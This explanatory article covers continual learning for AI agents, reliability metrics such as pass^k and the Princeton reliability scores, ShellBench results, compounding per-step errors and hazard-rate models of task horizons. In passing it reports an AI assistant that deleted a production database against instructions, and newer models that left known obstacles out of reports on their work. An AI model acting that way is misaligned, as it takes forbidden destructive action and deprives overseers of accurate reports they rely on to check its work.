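# Continual learning after deployment and the idea of a reliability threshold for AI agents

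## What is claimed about continual learning and a reliability threshold?

Continual learning is an AI system's ability to keep improving from experience after release without losing what it could do before. People routinely learn this way; for example, a new employee makes mistakes in her first month that she no longer makes in her sixth. Most AI systems in commercial use do this weakly or not at all, and some researchers and commentators consider this one of the main obstacles to AI that could hold down a job. They often also claim that progress will speed up sharply once AI systems become reliable enough or can learn from their own work. The "threshold" in this debate is the level at which that would happen, though people use the word for several different things.

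### Agents, weights and harnesses

In older AI research, an agent was anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. *AI Agents That Matter* points out that a thermostat fits this definition. Since the arrival of language models, the term "AI agent" has narrowed to mean a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a company's software.

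The model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight. The harness assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model can read while it works on the task. Here, the context contains the airline's rules, a list of available tools and the customer's message. The model writes a request to look up the booking. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this cycle until the job is done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the developer of the Claude models, stresses that any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. It also distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in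 the database.

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that control how strongly each unit of the network influences the others. Training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. After release they stay fixed, and telling a chatbot that it did a good job changes none of them. Transformer's magazine article *Teaching AI to learn* gives two reasons for keeping them fixed. First, new training overwrites old knowledge, because the same weights hold everything the model has learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how well agents learn on the job, traces its discovery to work on small networks in 1989. Second, if every conversation updated the model, people acting in bad faith could easily teach it racism, and well-meaning people would gradually wear away its original training too.

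Chatbots appear to remember their users because the harness stores notes from earlier conversations in a separate database, not in the model's weights, and puts the relevant ones back into the context.

### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do at least some of the time, and its reliability is how consistently and predictably it does it. Comparing two similarly named measures, pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), shows how much capability and reliability can differ. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for work where users need the same good result every time.

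An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts at a task has a 0.8% chance of failing three times in a row (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so its pass@3 is 99.2%. Its pass^3, the chance that it succeeds all three times, is 51.2% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A programmer who can generate three solutions and keep one that works will almost always get one, but a company that uses the same agent for three customers with the same problem will fail at least one of them about half the time.

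This arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at one task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) states that if the attempts are independent, pass^k is the success rate raised to the power k. This rule does not apply to a score averaged across many tasks. Suppose two agents both score 80% on a test of a hundred tasks. One has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its pass^3 is 51.2%. The other always succeeds on the same eighty tasks and always fails on the other twenty, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 80%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) addresses this by giving each task its own success probability and describing an agent by the distribution of those probabilities. A single run through the test cannot distinguish the two agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published scores too often rest on a single run.

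For many purposes, the agent that always fails the same twenty tasks is more useful, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Reliability therefore includes predictability as well as consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to add robustness, meaning that performance holds up when a tool fails or a user rephrases a request, and safety, meaning only how much damage failures do. They treat all four components as independent of raw capability. For example, their score for consistent outcomes on a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1, the maximum. Pass^k counts only consistent success, so it can rise through greater capability, greater consistency or both.

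Unlike these measures, the time horizon accounts for how long a task is. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A time horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate, since the same agent's 80% horizon will normally be shorter because agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks.

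### What counts as continual learning

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike informally define an effective continual learner as one that undergoes lasting updates during deployment, efficiently learns useful knowledge and skills from them, and does not catastrophically forget earlier abilities. These conditions are matters of degree. An agent that needs thousands of examples of a mistake before it stops making it satisfies the first condition, but it learns much less efficiently than an employee who needs to be told once. An update counts as lasting if the lesson survives for as long as it is useful.

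People disagree about whether stored notes count as continual learning. Two researchers who commented on an earlier wording of the definition thought it required changes to the weights, and so excluded an agent that writes instructions for its own later use. The final version includes both weight changes and stored notes. Transformer takes the stricter view that learning is a change in the weights, and that an agent with a notebook resembles the man in the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on himself because he cannot form new memories. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses "continual learning" in its title to describe agents whose weights never change.

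*Continual Learning Exam* gives a formal definition that covers both camps:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the harness keeps between tasks (notes, saved procedures, records of past cases), and e for the experience available at step n, including any feedback. The rule U turns the old state and the new experience into a new state. If the weights are frozen, the agent can learn only by changing s. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) also treats context and weights as two ways for one agent to adapt.

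If continual learning includes both updating weights and keeping notes, experiments can test how much an agent can learn through notes alone. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could produce something that works like learning on the job, without a breakthrough in updating weights. The essay presents part of this argument as an untested sketch.

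### Patel's argument

Much of the present interest goes back to a June 2025 essay by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help draft essays. These are short, self-contained language tasks, which ought to suit the models. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs and complained that they did not get better. In his view, a model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but its user cannot give it the kind of general feedback that makes a person improve.

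Patel then argues that employees are valuable mainly because they can build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies with practice, more than because of their raw intelligence. He asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written notes on what went wrong to the next student, who then tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, and he thinks someone who relies on written instructions to teach a language model is in much the same position as this teacher.

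Patel considers two remedies. Developers could use reinforcement learning, which is training that makes behaviour more likely when a higher reward score follows it. But somebody would have to build a practice environment for every small part of the job, which his human editors never needed to get good. Alternatively, the user could keep one long session going. Patel grants that models improve within a session, and that their suggestions are often good after he has rewritten a few of their paragraphs. But that understanding disappears when the session ends, and summaries preserve it badly. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it.

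From this he concludes that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that white-collar work would probably be automated within five years even if progress stalled.

Patel argues, however, that copies of a model could merge what they have learned, which human workers cannot do. If agents spread through the economy and learned on the job, and their developer pooled the lessons, a single model would in effect be learning every job at once. He expects a sharp jump in the value of AI when someone solves continual learning, and perhaps a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", which he thinks could happen without further advances in the algorithms. He expected this in the 2030s. His later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives reasons to doubt that the first company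 to solve continual learning would pull far ahead of its competitors.

The pessimistic half rests on one man's experience with the models of early 2025, and critics challenged it first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that several of the failures had ordinary fixes. A user can put curated examples of his style into the context, and a programmer can write the reason for an optimisation in the code, where the agent will see it. Mowshowitz added that firms spend years training people but have put far less effort into adapting a model to one job. He also thought that AI stuck at that level could still transform the economy, because businesses would rearrange their work around what it does well. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on Patel's essay, agreed that learning on the job matters but denied that reinforcement learning differs in kind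 from the way people learn. He wrote that models are worse than people at judging whether their own work went well and at learning much from each experience, but that they were improving at both. He also doubted that learning was the main limit on most useful tasks, because agents usually failed at programming jobs of a few hours by getting confused.

The optimistic half has less support. Pooling helps only if lessons from one company are useful in another, and merging lessons from thousands of jobs into one set of weights risks catastrophic forgetting. Greenblatt suggested that efficient learning might take so much computing power that the explosion would be slow. Patel himself expects broken early versions well before a system that learns as people do. If he is right, some of the value will arrive with those versions, and the jump may be much less sudden than he suggests.

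### Four meanings of "threshold"

Arguments about a reliability threshold may concern any of four things.

A small fall in the error rate can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. If every step has the same small chance of a mistake that makes the whole task fail, cutting that chance to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

The second is unchecked use, where it becomes cheap enough to run an agent without anyone checking its work. If a check costs £5 and catches every mistake, and a missed mistake costs £100, checking costs more than it saves once the agent makes mistakes on fewer than one task in twenty.

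The third is self-correction, where an agent corrects errors faster than it makes them, so fewer remain as the work goes on. This depends heavily on judging whether a piece of work went well, an ability that Greenblatt found weak.

The fourth is self-improvement, in which improvements help produce further improvements. Replying to Patel, the scenario writer Daniel Kokotajlo expected this to happen through research. Agents that program better than any human would, in his view, speed up the search for better algorithms, including those for continual learning.

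It is harder to say whether Patel's pooled copies would count as recursive self-improvement. *Continual Learning Exam* reserves that term for lasting changes that improve how later improvements come about. An agent that learns more and more jobs by a fixed procedure does not meet that standard. It would also have to get better at learning, or its new skills would have to bring in more work to learn from.

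Agents can take on longer tasks and be used unchecked even if the underlying technology doesn't improve any faster. Suppose an agent's error rate falls steadily by one percentage point a year, from 6% to 5% to 4%. At some point in the second year, the owner who pays £5 a check stops checking, the cost of each task drops, and orders may jump.

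## How reliable are AI agents now, and is the gap closing?

In a large test of everyday tasks in November 2026, the highest-scoring AI model was inconsistent on about a quarter of the tasks, succeeding on one attempt and failing on another. It is less clear whether reliability is catching up with capability, partly because it depends on how researchers score reliability.

### Princeton's measurements

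The claim that reliability lags behind capability rests mainly on work by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, first released in February 2026 and revised later that year. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the oldest from early 2024 and the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second came from τ-bench, where simulated airline customers ask for refunds and booking changes. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys.

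Every agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

They turned the results into twelve scores. The consistency scores measure whether repeated attempts end the same way, follow the same steps and use similar amounts of time and money. The robustness scores divide an agent's accuracy under the altered conditions by its normal accuracy, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% when tools fail scores 0.75. The main predictability score is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent is 90% confident, the squared difference is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it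 fails.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide rare disasters. They cite an incident in which the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

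Some components of reliability have improved more than others. In recent models, stated confidence matches the actual success rate much better than it used to. But if an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its confidence doesn't show its owner which answers to check. The ability to tell good answers from bad ones generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse. If an agent could flag its likely failures, a business could check only those cases and use the rest of its work unchecked.

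Most agents handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but many had trouble when a user rephrased a request. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the resources they used on a task could vary widely between attempts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

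As of late November 2026, the *Key Findings* on the team's public website, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, repeat these conclusions for the same 24 months and mention no newer models. They also report that an agent's reliability on one kind of work is a poor guide to its reliability on another. An agent that does well on open-ended research may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa.

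### ShellBench

The best evidence on how newer models perform over repeated attempts comes from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of personal assistants. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than ten million real requests to AI assistants. Each task gives the agent a realistic collection of emails, calendars, receipts and spreadsheets, typically nearly 200 files, some of them out of date or contradictory. Between 7 and 20 November 2026, the team ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, attempting each task three times at each setting. They left out one pairing of model and harness, which made a total of 53,100 runs.

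OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score and passed 62.5% of single attempts. Over three attempts at each task, it passed at least once on 75.1% of tasks but all three times on only 48.8%.

If Astra had the same 62.5% chance of passing every task, it would pass all three attempts on only about 24% of tasks. It did so twice as often, because it almost always passes some tasks and almost always fails others. Its three attempts gave mixed results on about 26% of tasks, and on those an owner cannot know what to expect.

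More computing power helps somewhat. Eleven of the twelve models scored higher at their highest effort level than at their lowest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19 percentage points. But the three leading models gained only three or four points each.

A failed attempt in ShellBench can still produce a useful answer. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement, and a typical task has seven or eight. In one task, the agent has to find a restaurant that all the guests at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because they did not name the files that supported their choice. Many of the failed answers would probably satisfy a person planning a dinner.

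The grading itself also varies. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail, so some of the agents' apparent inconsistency must come from the grader. Human reviewers checked a sample of its decisions on single requirements and agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. The grader may therefore be too harsh, though nobody independently checked its verdicts on whole tasks.

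The scores are also a poor guide to how often an assistant fails in ordinary use, because the builders considered difficulty when selecting tasks and tested candidate tasks on two strong models.

Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of runs. Astra had the lowest rate, at 9.4%. About one in ten attempts that met every correctness requirement still failed a safety requirement. In a task about freight bills, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

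But the 15.7% includes incomplete work as well as dangerous advice. In the public part of the benchmark, the safety requirement that agents failed most often was to make sure that someone would collect a child from school. They failed it in almost 80% of attempts, and an answer that never mentioned the child counted as a failure. Koc and colleagues found that an omission was enough to fail six of the ten most-failed safety requirements in that part.

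A smaller test had similar results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 realistic tasks in which nobody was trying to trick them, and checked whether they leaked private data. No agent was both fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks.

### Does the lag depend on how researchers score reliability?

Under Princeton's formula for consistent outcomes, (2p − 1)², where p is the chance of success on a task, an agent can become more useful and score worse. If its chance of success on every task rises from 20% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.36 to 0, because success and failure are now equally likely. At 80%, the score is back at 0.36. The formula is a sensible measure of how well an owner can anticipate the result, but it allows capability to rise a great deal while measured consistency stays the same. It may also help explain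 why small models score well on consistency, since a model that always fails a hard task is perfectly consistent on it.

ShellBench shows how much the choice of score matters. The table compares Astra with the average of all 59 model-harness pairings. The last row applies Princeton's formula to ShellBench's results.

| Score | Average | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a single attempt | 44.4% | 62.5% |
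| Passes all three attempts | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Consistent outcomes (Princeton's formula) | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Astra leads by about 18 percentage points on a single attempt and 21 points on three successes in a row, so by the latter measure the more capable agent is also much more reliable. Princeton's formula puts Astra only slightly ahead because it gives full marks for consistency when an agent fails all three attempts, which the average agent does on 39% of tasks. These figures compare models at one moment, so they cannot show whether reliability lagged over time. They do show that the same runs can lead to different conclusions depending on whether the reader cares about repeated success or predictable outcomes.

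The overall Princeton score is also slow to change because of its makeup. Robustness to broken tools and to altered data formats accounts for two-ninths of it, and most models were already near the maximum on both. Getting the same outcome on repeated attempts, which is what many people mean by reliability, accounts for only one-ninth. Taking the same steps each time accounts for another ninth, even though a customer who wants a refund has no reason to care about the order in which the agent looked things up. Rabanser and colleagues accept that these weights are a matter of judgement and that some users will want to leave parts out.

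Still, the weights cannot fully explain the lag, because outcome consistency alone also did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Four readers found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated outcome consistency, but the lag remains in the corrected version.

Noise is a more serious problem for comparisons between individual models. With only 26 tasks in the τ-bench set, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Five attempts per task are also too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent with an even chance on every task should score 0 for consistency, but over five attempts it will score about 0.2 on average, because it will sometimes succeed or fail four or five times by luck. Princeton also ran each benchmark in only one harness, and the results might have been different in another. In ShellBench, Astra passed 65% of attempts in one harness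 and 55% in another, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranged from 38% to 56%.

Faulty tasks explain part of the poor performance too. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full τ-bench set with the 26 sound tasks and found that almost every agent looked more predictable and safer on the sound ones. An agent that solves a task and says so confidently will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency or robustness, so wrong answer keys probably don't explain why agents succeed at a task once and fail the next time.

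An agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, so its consistency would not need separate study. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. Until agents are perfect, two equally accurate agents can still differ greatly in how safely a business can use them.

Their reply is right about today's agents, but the gap can begin to close before agents are perfect. Under their own formula, raising an agent's success rate on every task from 80% to 95% more than doubles its consistency, from 0.36 to 0.81. Consistency on a fixed set of tasks should therefore lag while agents are mediocre and catch up quickly once they are good. The lag will probably last longest on the hardest tasks agents can do, where they succeed only some of the time. High accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't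 guarantee that an agent will cope with a customer's unusually worded request, because the benchmark may contain only one wording.

### Real work and the newest models

Tests on paid work measure whether the result is good enough to use, and they usually count one result per task. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects when the index first came out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the improvement may not come entirely from the models themselves. Progress has been fast, but Fable 5's work still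 fell short on about five out of six projects.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member proposed testing AI repeatedly, as it improves, on tasks from people's real jobs. The group published a larger test on 17 November 2026. According to Epoch's summary in *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong gave real Epoch tasks to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the group's "employee standard". Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rank highest on Epoch's index of general capability, so a high rank evidently doesn't ensure that a model will do the group's work to that standard. The result alone doesn't show how close the models came, or whether they lacked the skill or had it but used it inconsistently.

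OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day and did publish a result on repeated attempts. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts. If the attempts are independent, the model's accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always solved the same questions and never the others, to 91%, if it had the same chance on every question. Without the single-attempt figure, nobody can tell how inconsistent the model is on this kind of work.

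Other evidence about the model is less encouraging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. An owner who relies on these reports will miss some failures, so leaving the agent unchecked is riskier. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that most of the reactions he has seen are negative.

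Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, was more impressed by Anthropic's newest model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), he argues that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts. The same model failed 38% of its attempts on ShellBench, though an attempt there can fail over something as small as an unnamed file. Both writers describe what working with a model is like, but neither measures how often the same request succeeds twice.

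There is still no good trend line for the newest agents. The Princeton paper ends with models from mid-2026, and ShellBench is a snapshot that includes GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra. ShellBench also leaves out the harnesses in the consumer products Muse, Dots and Claude Duet, as UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* notes, so users of those products may see better or worse results. Both teams repeated each task under identical conditions, so the agents they measured had no chance to learn from the previous attempt.

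## Why do small error rates ruin long tasks, and how much does reducing them help?

If one mistake is enough to ruin the work, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will fail a 70-step task more often than not. Small reductions in the error rate are valuable for the same reason. Real agents can do better or worse than this calculation predicts, because they repair some of their mistakes, but one mistake can also lead to more.

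### From error rates to task lengths

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake. As with repeated attempts at one task, the chances multiply, so it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the longest task it can complete at a success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a 1% error rate per step, p is 0.99, and the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With a 0.1% error rate, the task can be about 693 steps long for the same chance of success. A higher success rate requires a much shorter task. With a 1% error rate, the task can have at most 22 steps for an 80% chance of success and only one step for a 99% chance.

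When the error rate e is small, ln(p) is close to −e, and the length is roughly ln(1/s)/e. So halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, whatever success rate the user requires.

This is why a steady fall in errors can look like a surge in ability. If an agent's error rate per step falls by one percentage point a year, from 5% to 1%, the length of task it can complete half the time grows from 14 steps to 17, 23, 34 and then 69. The first year's improvement adds about three steps and the last year's adds 35, although a test of single steps would show the same one-point gain each year.

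In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this model to argue that short tests make AI progress look slower than it is. If the error rate halves each year, accuracy might go from 99% to 99.5% and then 99.75%. The gains on a short test shrink, even though the length of task the AI can complete keeps doubling.

The formula has no accuracy threshold, although they also write that small gains help "beyond a threshold" and point to sharp growth above about 80%. Cutting errors from 20% to 10% roughly doubles the task length, and so does cutting them from 0.2% to 0.1%. Plotted against accuracy, task length seems to rise suddenly because each further percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

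### Models that make more mistakes after seeing their own

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether models have a constant error rate. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

The experiment used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, which were not allowed to write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, its chance of having made no mistakes would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

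Accuracy was falling as the task went on, either because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone did some harm. But accuracy fell further in all the models as the share of wrong answers rose. This included much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect when the earlier answers were all correct. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They explain that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

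The effect disappeared in Qwen3 when it reasoned before answering. Its accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because it worked out each turn without referring to its previous answers. Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations in one go. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If the simple model holds, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps.

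Some newer models can still be misled by their own earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spatial puzzles, with and without errors in its earlier turns. The model's accuracy on a puzzle without the errors correlated only moderately (0.52) with its accuracy with them. The paper takes this as a sign that bad context can mislead even a model that starts out confident, but the correlation doesn't measure how much the errors lowered accuracy.

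The evidence on the strongest models is less direct. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored lower as the number of stages increased. In one set of tasks, Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, though the drop was much smaller in OpenAI's own programming harness. But a constant error rate would also produce a decline, so this doesn't show that Astra's early mistakes cause later ones. It's still unclear whether self-conditioning affects the best reasoning models.

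If one mistake makes later ones more likely, long tasks should fail more often than pⁿ predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports this for several of the ten models it tested. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, which implies about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it passed only 22.2%. The average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, above the roughly 34% that the same calculation predicts. Longer tasks do not always consist of more steps of the same difficulty, so this comparison can overestimate or underestimate how much mistakes compound.

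Even within one task, a single error rate may be too simple. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B processed 400 records in a row with its reasoning turned off. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps, but its error rate at spotting repeated records rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the earlier copies of some records were by then much further back.

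### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Most real work doesn't divide neatly into equal steps. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. He proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. This chance is the hazard rate. If it is constant, the agent has a half-life h, and its success rate on a task of length t is

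S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord compared this curve with results from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software. METR had found that the agents' 50% horizons were doubling about every seven months. Ord's curve fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own, despite having one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is well within the uncertainty. Ord made the comparison by drawing his curves over METR's graphs, and left a formal statistical comparison to others.

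The constant hazard model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, or that the results might mix people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use for risks that change over time:

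S(t) = exp(−(t/L)^k)

L sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as with a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the start of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people.

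This changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he concludes that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. He puts k at about 0.6 for most models and notes that it has changed little as they improved. Newer models have longer horizons because their hazard is lower throughout the task, but it doesn't seem to fall any faster as they work.

What a horizon means depends heavily on k. In March 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. The table shows the other values each curve gives for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

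| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 3.4 hours | 6.5 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 20% |

For the same 50% horizon, an agent with a falling hazard does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than an agent with a constant hazard. Someone who needs 99% success would be much better off with the constant hazard. The horizons METR reports from its own Weibull fit for Opus 4.6 imply an even lower k, about 0.5.

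The 99% figures are unreliable, though. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others, and METR also found little difference between them in later tests. Yet Ord calculates that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. The curves are similar where there is plenty of data, but they differ widely at the near-perfect success rates that many jobs require.

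A few failures on easy tasks can also distort the whole fitted curve. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which made the curve much steeper. The estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

### Falling risk or a mixture of tasks?

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like Hamilton's, which seem to show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, cannot establish this because they compare short tasks with different, longer ones, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

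Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, and the agent's half-life on them is 100 hours. The rest are hard, and its half-life on those is one hour. The agent succeeds on about half of the five-hour tasks, and nearly all of its successes are on easy ones. On 20-hour tasks it still succeeds 44% of the time, whereas a constant hazard with a five-hour half-life would predict 6%. A Weibull curve fitted to these results would show a falling hazard, even though the hazard within each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

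Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at each moment if it hasn't failed yet, stays constant, falls or rises during the task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at an equally difficult task of double the length. Succeeding twice is harder if the hazard falls, because the agent has to get through the risky early part both times, and easier if it rises, because the agent never reaches the riskier second half of the longer task.

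Zhao applied this idea to METR's published attempts and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. The results suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's older data and for nine of the ten strongest in the newer data. But when Zhao kept only the newer data's tasks whose lengths came from timing people, the results suggested a rising hazard for none of those ten. The analysis assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao also notes that difficulty for an AI may grow faster than the time a person needs, which would look like a rising hazard even if agents don't get worse as they work.

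The dispute affects how to build better agents. Hamilton suggests training models to reduce their hazard over the course of a task, as people seem to. But if the falling curve comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, people may not have such a skill for models to copy.

Differences in difficulty also make an "80% horizon" ambiguous. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), notes that it can mean the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, which is roughly what METR calculates. It can also mean the length at which the agent succeeds on 80% of all tasks, including the unusually hard ones. Moss finds that the second horizon is about a tenth as long as the first. The second is the relevant one for a company that gives an agent whatever work comes in.

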